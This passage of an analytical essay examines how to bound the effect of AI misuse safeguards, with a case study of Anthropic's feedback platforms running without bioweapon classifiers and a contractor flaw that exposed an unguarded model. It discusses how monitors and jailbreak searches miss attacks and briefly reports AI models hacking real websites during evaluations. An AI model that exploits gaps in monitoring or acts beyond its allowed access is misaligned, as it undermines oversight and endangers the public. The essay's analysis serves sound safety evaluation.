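Misuse falls by 40%. In both groups, 5% of misused accounts lead to a victim, compared with at most 1 in 20,000 of the others. Yet the number of victims rises by 10%, because the safeguard also affects harm in a way that doesn't involve misuse.

### Learning from many past changes

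A surrogate can be strongly linked to an outcome in individual people and still be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect on that outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Among patients given drug treatment before surgery, those with no tumour left by the time of the operation had a 56% lower rate of later events, such as relapse or death, than the others. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those later events. By contrast, in 8 trials of a different kind of breast cancer treatment, the effect on another surrogate, disease-free survival, explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

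One reason for such a gap is that low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures, whatever treatment they get. Misuse and harm could be linked in the same way. A committed fraudster asks the model for help and also defrauds people, so misuse would correlate with fraud even if the model's help made no difference.

Predicting a treatment's effect on an outcome from a surrogate depends on trial-level surrogacy, meaning that effects on the surrogate predict effects on the outcome across many trials. Schultzberg applies this idea to changes in AI products, treating each past change as a trial, to ask whether a company can release a change because it did well on an offline test, without a live experiment on users. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition and trial-level surrogacy are logically independent. For example, a surrogate might carry the whole effect of every change, but if its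 link to the outcome differs from one change to the next, it may not help predict the next change's effect.

With enough past changes, a company can estimate how test effects relate to effects on users, and release a new change only if the risk that it fails to help users is below, say, 10%. The company first has to correct for noise in both measurements. In Schultzberg's main illustration, test effects explain 60% of the variation in true effects on users, but without the correction, the estimate is only 24%.

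Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of randomised experiments by the website Upworthy. A language model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but after correction the effect on the rating explained only 2.3% of the variation in the effect on clicks. To keep the risk below 10%, a headline change would have had to raise the rating by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required a live experiment for every change.

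This is an extreme case, since clarity and clicks are different goals and a clear headline may remove the reason to click. It is weak evidence about proxies in general, but it shows that a precisely measured proxy can be almost useless. Pooling different kinds of change can also make a proxy look more predictive than it is. Schultzberg constructs two kinds of change for which the test predicts nothing within either kind, yet explains 81% of the variation when they are pooled. A company could make this mistake by pooling spam filters with identity checks.

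A company can't build such a record for harm it never observes, because each entry needs an estimate of how a past change affected harm. A company that has tested ten safeguards may have ten estimates of their effects on flags, but it has none of their effects on harm, so it can't fit a relationship between the two. Schultzberg describes a milder version of the problem. Once a company releases changes based on the test alone, it stops measuring their effects on users and can't notice if the relationship weakens. The remedy is to send a random share of those changes to live experiments, which works because the company can count clicks whenever it likes.

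For fraud, banks' complaints might provide a partial record, though complaints are proxies too. For harms as rare and severe as a biological attack, even perfect recording would leave almost no events to compare. A relationship between a proxy and harm learned in one period may also not last. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on progression-free survival explained 98% of the variation in effects on overall survival across 10 early trials, but 46% in a later analysis of 22. They suggest that the growing choice of later treatments may weaken such relationships.

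Economists have a method that needs only one experiment, provided that a second dataset records the surrogate and the final outcome for the same people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) extends it to cases where hidden traits affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For fraud, the second dataset would have to link conversations to victims, and police files would do this only for fraudsters who got caught. The method also assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Since neither dataset records both treatment and outcome, the data can't reveal violations of this assumption, such as the case of the 50 victims who got no warning.

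Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take an approach closer to bounding. They score a surrogate by how well it predicts treatment effects on individuals in the worst case their model allows. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate is misleading, the score shrinks toward zero, which is the score for ignoring the surrogate. But their method, too, starts from a trial that recorded the true outcome.

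### Users who go elsewhere

Even without a record of harm, the company can list what the safeguard's effect on harm depends on. The largest unknown may be displacement, where people the safeguard stops get help from another system. Kireyev found that refusals make some users stop writing, but the company cannot tell from its logs whether a user who stops has given up on fraud or opened a rival's chatbot.

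Let d be the displacement share, the share of stopped misusers who turn to another system. Let h now be the share of stopped misusers who would have caused harm with this system's help, and k the share of those who switch who cause harm with the other system's help. If the safeguard provokes no misuse and changes nothing else, it reduces harm by

$$(p_0-p_1)\,(h-d\,k)$$

Working without any AI counts as another system, usually one with a low k. If the other system is just as useful for fraud, k equals h and the reduction is (p0 − p1) × h × (1 − d), which ranges from (p0 − p1) × h if nobody switches to zero if everybody does. If the other system is more useful, the reduction can be negative.

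When the detector was equally accurate in both groups, misuse fell by between 444 and 1,335 accounts per million. If h is 5%, the bounds on harm are:

| Displacement share | Harm rate on the other system | Cases of harm prevented per million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not relevant | 22 to 67 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 5% | 11 to 67 |
| 0 to 1 | 5% | 0 to 67 |
| 0 to 1 | 5% to 10% | −67 to 67 |

The claim that harm fell has a breakdown point at a displacement share of h/k. If the other system is twice as dangerous, the claim fails once half of the stopped misusers switch to it. A safeguard on the most capable system is therefore easier to defend than one on a system with many equally capable rivals. The displacement share also depends on what other companies do, since people have less reason to switch to a rival with the same safeguard.

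A safeguard may reduce one kind of misuse but shift people to another, as may have happened with prescription opioids in the United States. In August 2010, a version of the opioid painkiller OxyContin that is harder to inject or snort replaced the original there. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* describes this and other limits on prescription opioids as largely successful in reducing overdoses from those drugs, but adds that they may have pushed people toward heroin and fentanyl. A study by Cicero and colleagues, summarised in *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*, found that after the new version came out, heroin use rose among people entering treatment for opioid dependence.

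OxyContin misuse fell after the drug was reformulated to deter abuse. The effect on total harm is less clear, because the evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons and other things changed at the same time. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* reports that overdose deaths and poison control calls related to the drug fell, but that researchers still dispute whether requiring abuse-deterrent formulations would much reduce harm in the whole population.

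### Estimating harm with a model

A company can instead model how attackers behave and calculate the harm. Testing the safeguard alone doesn't show how much harm results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model, usually ends when the answers appear, so the testers don't learn whether a user could have done anything with them.

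*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) connects the time needed to get past safeguards to the risk of harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns novices who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A red team works through a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes to get past the safeguards. The uplift model, which estimates how much an AI assistant adds to the risk, then treats this time as a delay. If a novice needs 30 days to reach some chance of success with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30, the novice reaches the same chance after 60 days, by which time many novices will have given up.

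The expected damage per year is

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

where a is the number of attempts per year, D the damage from a successful one, f(t) the distribution of how long people keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The analyst calculates R with no assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one, changing only p(t).

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, half of which last 30 days and half 60, and that the safeguards double the time everything takes:

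| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 60 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.10 |
| Guarded assistant | 0.8% | 2% | 0.14 |
| Unguarded assistant | 2% | 6% | 0.40 |

The safeguards prevent 0.26 successes per year, and releasing the guarded assistant adds 0.04. Clymer and colleagues focus on the added risk because they aim to show that it stays below a threshold. The added risk is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the chances of success without an assistant were half as large, it would rise from 0.04 to 0.09.

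Most of the inputs are judgements:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts' judgement |
| Damage per success | Experts' judgement |
| How long people keep trying | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with the unguarded assistant | Experts' judgement, informed by tests of the model's capabilities |
| Harmful requests per day | Experts' judgement, informed by the same tests |
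| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-team results, extrapolated and adjusted for account bans |

Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say some of its assumptions are false, but that the developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Conservative assumptions are sensible for a safety case, but they don't give a cautious estimate of what a safeguard achieves. If an expert doubles the estimated number of misuse attempts to be cautious, the number of successes that the safeguards appear to prevent also doubles.

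The model also has no separate term for displacement to rival systems. It assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order and only take longer, so experts have to allow for rival systems when they judge the chance of success without the assistant. A company that prefers bounds can keep the equation and replace each judgement with a range. In the example, if there are 5 to 20 attempts a year and the average chance of success without the assistant is 0.5% to 1.4%, the guarded assistant adds 0 to 0.18 successes a year.

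### A trial of one link

Experiments can replace some of these judgements. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI system and compare what they achieve with what others achieve without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet with language models and 76 to use it without them.

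Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. So few successes are weak evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% and 19%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models may have helped with parts of the work, such as growing cells, where 69% of people with them succeeded compared with 55% of the others, though chance could explain that difference. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

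This ratio limits what a safeguard can achieve on such tasks. At most, a safeguard could send every user back to the ordinary internet, which would reduce the success rate by 30% at a ratio of 1.42. At the ends of the interval, the success rate would fall by 62% or rise by 35%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend judging such results against an effect large enough to matter, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The pooled interval excludes an improvement that large, but for a catastrophic harm a twofold improvement might matter too.

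The models' safety classifiers were off during the trial, so it compares unguarded models with no models and doesn't test a safeguard. The control group had no language models at all, whereas a real user blocked by one company may have several other companies' models to choose from. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into a complete project, so the trial leaves out steps where a model might help more or less than it did on the tested tasks. More capable models have since replaced the mid-2025 models used in the trial. The tasks were safe substitutes for dangerous work, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on such substitutes doesn't always predict performance on the dangerous work itself.

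## A worked case: eleven months of traffic without blocking classifiers

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company's human feedback platforms ran for eleven months without the blocking classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. On these platforms, people hired through outside vendors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers ran on none of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

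The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the blocking and also the recording of classifier hits. The log for those eleven months would therefore have been empty even if every conversation had been about weapons. The sensitivity of the live record, s, was zero, so the empty log is compatible with any amount of misuse, from none to all 133 million exchanges. (A shadow run also leaves blocking off, but it keeps the scores.)

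### What the later review found

Anthropic still had transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5, one of its language models, over every human turn from the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. As The Next Web reports, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Who produced the transcript | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | none reported |
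| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff read 92 transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. A handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning their content could serve legitimate or harmful work.

About 95% of the flags came from Anthropic's teams or from people whose job was to ask for dangerous material. Their requests may read exactly like an attacker's, although their purpose is innocent.

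Since staff confirmed no misuse, the lower bound on the number of misuse transcripts is zero. The upper bound has to account for the flagged transcripts that nobody read and the misuse that the scan or the readers missed.

The random sample of 30 limits how many of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could be misuse. If 35 were misuse, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only 4.8% of the time, so with 95% confidence at most 34 were, or 9%. The 3/n rule gives 10%, which is slightly too high because 30 is a sizeable part of 378.

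This limit is loose for a group that deserves close attention. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That role would have given the attacker a good excuse for asking about weapons. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could read the other 348 in 58 hours. But the limit of 34 already assumes that readers can tell an attacker from a tester, which may not be possible from the transcript alone. Comparing each conversation with the tester's assigned task would probably reveal more.

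We can't infer anything from the sample about the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. An analyst can set them aside by asking only about misuse by contractors, or by assuming that no employee misused the models.

### How much the review could have missed

Now leave out the red-teaming exercises and consider the remaining contractor conversations. Let s be the share of misuse transcripts that the scan would flag and the readers would then recognise. If the review catches each one independently, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule limits their number to about 3/s:

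| Share of misuse the review catches (s) | 95% limit on misuse transcripts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 300 |
| Unknown | No useful limit |

(The approximation is a little too cautious when s is large. At 0.5, the exact limit is 4.)

To show that there were fewer than 100 misuse transcripts, Anthropic only has to show that the review catches more than 3% of them, so it doesn't need a precise estimate of s. That is a modest requirement for a capable language model, but Anthropic still needs evidence that the review meets it. Neither The Next Web nor rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives a figure for s or mentions a check of unflagged transcripts.

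Randomly sampling unflagged traffic would be a poor way to get a tight limit here. If reviewers read 10,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, there could still be about 40,000 harmful exchanges among the 133 million. To lower that limit to 30, they would have to read more than 13 million exchanges and again find no misuse.

Testing the review on conversations known to be harmful would take much less work. The red-teaming exercises may already provide some. If the testers' assignments showed that 500 of their transcripts contained harmful biological requests, and the scan flagged 378 of those, its sensitivity to such requests would be about 76%. Real attackers might disguise their requests better than the testers did, though nobody could have adapted to this scan, because Anthropic ran it afterwards.

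The value of s depends on more than the scan's sensitivity. According to rud.is, the review covered "retained transcripts", so if Anthropic had deleted some conversations, any misuse in them would count as missed. A scan of human turns may also miss a harmless-looking question that got a dangerous answer. The readers then had to recognise misuse in the transcripts the scan flagged. If Anthropic kept 90% of the misuse transcripts, the scan flagged 60% of those and the readers recognised 70% of the flagged ones, s would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, and the limit would be about eight.

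The limits also depend on how readers classify the dual-use conversations. If there were five, and readers counted all of them as misuse instead of none, the limit would rise from 6 to 21 at s = 0.5 and from 30 to 105 at s = 0.1. If nobody can settle those five cases, the company should report the higher limits and keep zero as the lower bound.

### Counting people instead of transcripts

Anthropic's assumption that a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated help also matters, as rud.is notes. If the assumption is right, the review may have been much better at catching people than the table suggests.

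Suppose a contractor held 30 conversations about a weapon, and the review had an independent 10% chance of catching each. The chance of missing all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Finding nothing would then rule out even one such contractor at 95% confidence.

But the misses may not be independent. A contractor who presented every question as vaccine research might fool the review all 30 times. If 10% of attackers get caught and the other 90% have a pretext that always works, the limit is back to about 30 people. To find out which calculation applies, the company would have to test the review on whole projects, each built around a single pretext.

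### The most the classifiers could have prevented

A safeguard can't prevent more misuse than there would have been without it. The misuse rate with the safeguard, p1, can't be negative, so

$$p_1-p_0 \ge -p_0$$

Any upper limit on p0 is therefore also an upper limit on the misuse the safeguard could have prevented. If s was at least 0.5, perfect classifiers would have prevented at most about six misuse transcripts in the contractor conversations outside red-teaming. For the red-teaming exercises, the limit is 34 transcripts if the scan flagged all the misuse there, and higher if it didn't.

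This argument needs no comparison group and doesn't assume that flags would have been equally accurate with the classifiers on. The analyst only has to know how accurate the review was on the traffic without classifiers. However, the resulting bounds always include zero effect. They can show that there was little misuse for a safeguard to prevent, but not that the safeguard would have prevented any.

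The limit may also leave out deterrence. If contractors believed the classifiers were on, some may have decided not to ask for help with weapons. The transcripts would then show how people behave when a safeguard is secretly off, and people may behave worse when they know it is off. Reviewing the transcripts could not reveal the misuse that this belief prevented.

Preventing even a few cases can have a large benefit if the potential harm is severe. Preventing six spam messages does little good, but one of six conversations about a pathogen might help someone cause a catastrophe.

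### Why the result doesn't carry over to public users

Suppose the review had been perfect and had found that none of the 50,000 people misused a model. Suppose also that they were a random sample of the public. By the 3/n rule, up to 60 people per million could still be misusers. On a service with 100 million users, that would be up to 6,000 people.

The contractors were not a random sample. They had a contract and assigned work, and presumably knew that the company would keep what they wrote. Their vetting was weak. The Next Web quotes Anthropic admitting that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker its reports describe, individuals or small groups with limited resources. But someone looking for help with a weapon would usually find it easier to open an ordinary account than to get hired.

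Anthropic did find biological misuse elsewhere during an overlapping period. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* counts five biological case studies among them. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

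If Anthropic judged those cases correctly, the lower bound on misuse outside the feedback platforms is above zero. The five cases don't give a rate, because Anthropic selected notable and novel examples. They also don't show how much misuse the classifiers prevented.

### What "none seen" is worth

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared while the gap was still open. It rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The protections it lists for the more capable models include real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. At the time, about 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted were using models with no blocking classifiers.

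Anthropic has since acknowledged that in February it did not consider the feedback platforms a source of risk. It had no record of misuse there because it was not recording hits or looking for misuse. A reader of the February report could have found the lack of recorded misuse reassuring only by assuming that the listed safeguards covered all the traffic.

The February report also lists searches for widely available universal jailbreaks, which work for most questions in a field. If such a search finds none, the upper limit on how many exist is about 3/r, where r is the chance that the search finds any given jailbreak. For example, if each forum post stays up for only a day and a company checks on one random day a week, r is 1/7 and the limit is about 21 jailbreaks.

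For public jailbreaks, r could be much higher than this, because staff can also find the methods that novices can find. "None seen" is therefore fairly good evidence about attackers who depend on public methods, provided the company searches often and in the right places. It provides almost no evidence about attackers who develop their own methods and keep them private.

thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes from the August edition that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. That suggests those channels miss a good deal, although finding a new attack is a different task from finding a published one. A company could use outside discoveries to measure r. If outsiders found ten jailbreaks that were circulating publicly and the company's own search had missed all ten, it could be 95% confident that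 r was below 26%. The limit from an empty search would then be no lower than about 12.

Anthropic has published figures of this kind for another set of monitors, which look for signs that AI agents inside the company are acting against their users' intentions. One monitor reads only 0.2% of some internal traffic that involves tools. Even if it never made a mistake, finding no incidents in that sample would be consistent with up to 1,500 in the full traffic. A second stage then filters out false alarms, and thezvi notes that in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. If it discards half, the limit doubles to 3,000. These monitors don't measure misuse by people, but the figures show how much partial coverage weakens a finding of zero.

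thezvi also cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Its earlier count was zero because it had not looked for such incidents.

### Anthropic's reading of the risk

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap on the feedback platforms increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that sustained help is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but argues that one exchange could still matter a great deal if it removed the one obstacle holding an attacker back. If so, the review has to be good at catching single transcripts, because it may not get 30 chances to catch an attacker.

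The company is more worried about what the gap implies for the rest of its safeguards. It now thinks similar problems are more likely to exist without its knowledge, and it has raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low. This is reasonable even though staff found no clear misuse, because they reviewed only traffic from a gap Anthropic already knew about. That gap had lasted eleven months and gone unnoticed in a company-wide risk assessment, so other gaps could plausibly have gone unnoticed too.

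The same platforms had a second failure. The Next Web reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

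Outsiders still have to take most of this evidence on trust. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the Risk Reports "still largely rely on self-reporting". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, can request an external review of the reports but had not done so for the August edition. An external reviewer could estimate s by hiding test conversations among the old transcripts and counting how many the scan and the readers catch.

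## Reporting the bounds and deciding with them

If we assume equal accuracy, misuse in the invented trial fell by between 444 and 1,335 accounts per million. Allowing for sampling error widens that range to about 360 to 1,600. The standard error (the typical size of chance error) is 44 at the lower end and 133 at the upper end.

### Two kinds of confidence interval

To allow for chance, the analyst moves each end of the bounds outward by a number of standard errors that depends on what the interval should cover. An interval for the whole identified set contains every value between the true bounds in 95% of trials. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed an interval that contains the true effect in 95% of trials, wherever it lies in the set. If the set is wide, the true effect can't be close to both ends, so only one end is at risk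 of missing it and a margin of 1.645 standard errors is enough, instead of the usual 1.96.

| What the interval covers | Standard errors added | Fall in misuse per million |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds without sampling error | 0 | 444 to 1,335 |
| The true effect | 1.645 | 371 to 1,555 |
| The whole identified set | 1.96 | 357 to 1,597 |

The smaller margin is too small when the bounds are narrow. Suppose the company knew that sensitivity was between 0.50 and 0.51, with no false flags. The fall would then lie between 784 and 800, with a standard error of about 80, so sampling error could put the whole interval above or below the true effect. The interval would contain the true effect in only about 92% of trials. Imbens and Manski increase the margin as the bounds narrow, to about 1.87 standard errors here and 1.96 when the bounds coincide. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially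 Identified Parameters*, found that their most general result depends on a hidden condition about how precisely the data determine the distance between the bounds, and reworked the problem without that condition.

The wider interval is safer for making decisions. Molinari cites Henry and Onatski's argument that policymakers who want robust decisions may prefer to cover the whole set, and covering it adds little width here. She also recommends reporting the estimated bounds beside the interval so that readers can see how much of its width is due to chance.

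Some bounds need other methods. With two flags, the lower limit on the fall in misuse was the largest of four estimated falls, and the largest estimate is more likely to be one that chance has inflated. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) also adds standard errors to estimated bounds, but its main assumption is unlikely to hold for limits like this one.

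### Why rare flags need exact intervals

These margins assume that chance errors follow a bell curve. Imbens and Manski's proof requires the variance of the outcome to stay above some positive minimum, and the variance of a rare outcome is close to zero. How well the bell curve fits depends on the number of flags or misusers found, not the number of accounts. It fits well with 1,000 and 600 flags, but badly with the handful of misusers that an audit finds.

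Suppose reviewers find 3 misusers in a sample where each account represents 100, so the estimate is 300. The usual formula puts the total between −40 and 640, although a negative number is impossible. An exact interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.62 to 8.77, which puts the total between 62 and 877. If reviewers find no misusers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if they had proved there were none.

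The company should therefore calculate an exact confidence interval for each small count, then find the widest bounds that any combination of values in those intervals allows. With two counts, a 97.5% interval for each gives at least 95% confidence overall.

### A table that adds one assumption at a time

A company can report its bounds in a table like this one for the invented trial. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. Effects are changes in misused accounts per million, and the 95% intervals cover the whole range between the bounds.

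| Assumption added | Bounds | 95% interval | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond random assignment | −1,000,000 to +1,000,000 | the same | Assignment records |
| In each group, s is 0.3 to 0.9 and f is 0 to 0.0004 | −3,111 to +1,333 | −3,320 to +1,510 | Detector tests on known cases |
| There are no false flags | −2,667 to +889 | −2,880 to +1,060 | Reviewers read all 1,600 flagged accounts and confirm every one |
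| s1/s0 is 0.8 to 1.25 | −1,733 to −278 | −1,980 to −180 | Testers who get help with fraud in both groups |
| s1/s0 is exactly 1 | −1,333 to −444 | −1,590 to −360 | None that could establish it |

The intervals reflect only chance variation in the flag counts, not possible errors in the stated ranges for s and f. If reviewers confirm only some of the flags, the confirmed counts replace 1,000 and 600.

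The conclusion that misuse fell first appears when the company limits the sensitivity ratio to between 0.8 and 1.25, so critics should examine that assumption. The evidence for it is thin. In the earlier test, with 200 successful testers in each group, the confidence interval for the ratio went down to 0.73. At the same detection rates, the company would need about 620 in each group to raise the lower limit to 0.8. Real misusers might also become more careful in ways that testers don't. The company should therefore print the breakdown point (0.6, or about 0.66 after allowing for chance) under the table.

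### The law of decreasing credibility

In the table, Manski's law that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible follows from logic. Anyone who accepts a row must also accept the rows above it, so adding rows can't make the assumptions more likely to all be true.

The law doesn't specify how much each assumption reduces credibility. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, offers no formula for judging credibility either, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as believable and "believable" as credible. If reviewers have read every flagged account, assuming that there are no false flags reduces credibility only a little. Assuming that the two detection rates are exactly equal reduces it a great deal, because two rates are almost never identical, and it only moves the cautious end of the bounds from −278 to −444.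 A sensible company would therefore stop before that row.

He also rejects choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. "Nobody changed how they write their requests" is simpler than "some people did", but that doesn't make it more likely. The usual remedy is better data. *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (Manski, 2025) describes the law as a dilemma for research with given data, which richer data can ease.

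### Deciding when the sign is unknown

Suppose the company can defend only its ranges for s and f. The effect then lies between −0.0031 and +0.0013 per account, and the company still has to decide whether to deploy the safeguard. Let L be the cost of one act of misuse, here one misused account. Let c be the safeguard's cost per account, including the cost of blocking innocent users.

Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result the company could have had if it had known the truth. The minimax-regret rule picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the company deploys, its regret is largest when misuse rises by 0.0013, because it has paid for the safeguard and got more misuse:

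$$c + 0.0013\,L$$

If it doesn't deploy, its regret is largest when the safeguard would have cut misuse by 0.0031. It has saved c but suffered misuse it could have prevented:

$$0.0031\,L - c$$

The company should deploy if the first amount is smaller than the second, which means

$$c < \frac{0.0031-0.0013}{2}\,L = 0.0009\,L$$

If an act of misuse costs $1,000, the company can minimize its largest possible regret by deploying the safeguard only if it costs less than about 90 cents per account. If the safeguard costs 20 cents per account, the largest possible regret is $1.50 per account with deployment and $2.90 without it. The cut-off is the midpoint of the bounds with the sign reversed, and adding sampling error to both ends hardly changes it.

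Other rules lead to different decisions with the same data. A maximin rule compares the worst total loss under each choice. Misuse could be as high as 0.0033 per account without the safeguard and 0.0020 with it, so this rule favours deployment if c is below 0.0013L. A company that refuses to deploy anything that could increase misuse would reject this safeguard even if it were free.

A Bayesian assigns probabilities to the possible effects and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose two Bayesians agree that the safeguard either did nothing, because people learned to evade the detector, or cut misuse by 0.0013. One thinks evasion is 80% likely and the other 20%.

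| Rule | Deploy if the cost per account is below |
|---|---|
| Never risk an increase in misuse | no cost is low enough |
| Bayesian who thinks evasion is 80% likely | 0.0003L |
| Minimax regret | 0.0009L |
| Bayesian who thinks evasion is 20% likely | 0.0011L |
| Maximin | 0.0013L |

Deployment minimises maximum regret at a cost of 0.0005L but not at 0.0010L. The first Bayesian opposes deployment at the lower cost, and the second favours it at the higher cost.

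Minimax regret is a reasonable default when nobody can defend a set of probabilities, but it depends entirely on the two ends of the bounds. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, notes that critics often object to minimax rules because the worst case may be implausible. Here, each end requires the detector to catch 90% of misusers in one group and 30% in the other. Maximin, which judges decision rules by their worst-case welfare, has a different weakness. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a large class of such problems, no rule does better by that standard than one that ignores all the data.

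Waiting for a statistically significant result is also a decision rule, and an extreme one. Opocher reports Tetenov's calculation that, when the data determine the effect, using a one-sided test at the 5% level amounts to treating the regret from adopting a bad policy as about 102 times as important as the regret from rejecting a good one. Few people would weigh the regret from adopting a harmless but useless safeguard that heavily against the regret from failing to prevent fraud.

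Narrower bounds can make the choice of rule unimportant. If the company can defend a sensitivity ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, misuse fell by at least 0.00028 per account. Every rule in the table then favours deployment at any cost below 0.00028L, provided the Bayesians assign probability only to values within the bounds.

### Deploying to some accounts

The company can reduce its largest regret further by covering only some accounts. Manski shows that the best share to cover under minimax regret is the largest possible regret from not deploying, divided by the sum of that regret and the largest possible regret from full deployment. At 20 cents per account, the share is 2.90/(2.90 + 1.50), or 66%. The largest regret is then about 99 cents per account, compared with $1.50 for full deployment. The uncovered accounts also serve as a random holdout, so the company can keep learning and adjust the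 share.

Manski acknowledges that people object to treating equals unequally. Although everyone starts with the same chance of each treatment, they don't all receive the same one. For safeguards there is also a practical objection, because misusers can move to accounts without the safeguard and the calculation assumes that they don't.

Sampling error can also make it optimal to randomise. Opocher describes a 2012 result by Stoye for cases where the true effect may differ from the measured one by up to b, in addition to sampling error. If b is less than about 1.25 standard errors, the company should deploy the safeguard if the estimated effect is beneficial, and otherwise not. For larger values of b, it should deploy with a probability that depends on the estimate, and if b is so large that the data exclude nothing, that probability should be 50%. In the trial, 1.25 standard errors is 50 accounts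 per million. If the effect on misuse could differ from the effect on flags by 500 per million and the safeguard cost nothing, the company should deploy with a probability of about 84%.

A larger trial makes deliberate randomising more likely to be optimal, because the noisier estimate from a smaller trial already adds some randomness to the decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the data leave much about the effect undetermined, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. Opocher says such rules are rarely used in practice, since few policymakers would assign a policy by lottery. A company that already runs random holdouts might find it easier to do so.

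### Objections to reporting bounds

Wide bounds can show which data to buy next, though many people think they are useless. Manski recounts that the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, and that Cochran later dismissed the resulting values as too large to be useful. Here, with only the ranges for s and f, the 95% interval is about 4,830 accounts per million wide, and a trial of unlimited size would reduce that only to 4,444. Reviewing the flagged accounts reduces the width of the bounds to 3,556, and limiting the sensitivity ratio reduces it to 1,455. The company should therefore spend its money on comparing sensitivity between the groups rather than on enrolling more accounts. Wide bounds are less useful when no affordable data would narrow them, as with misusers who never reveal their purpose, but a single estimate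 would still hide the uncertainty.

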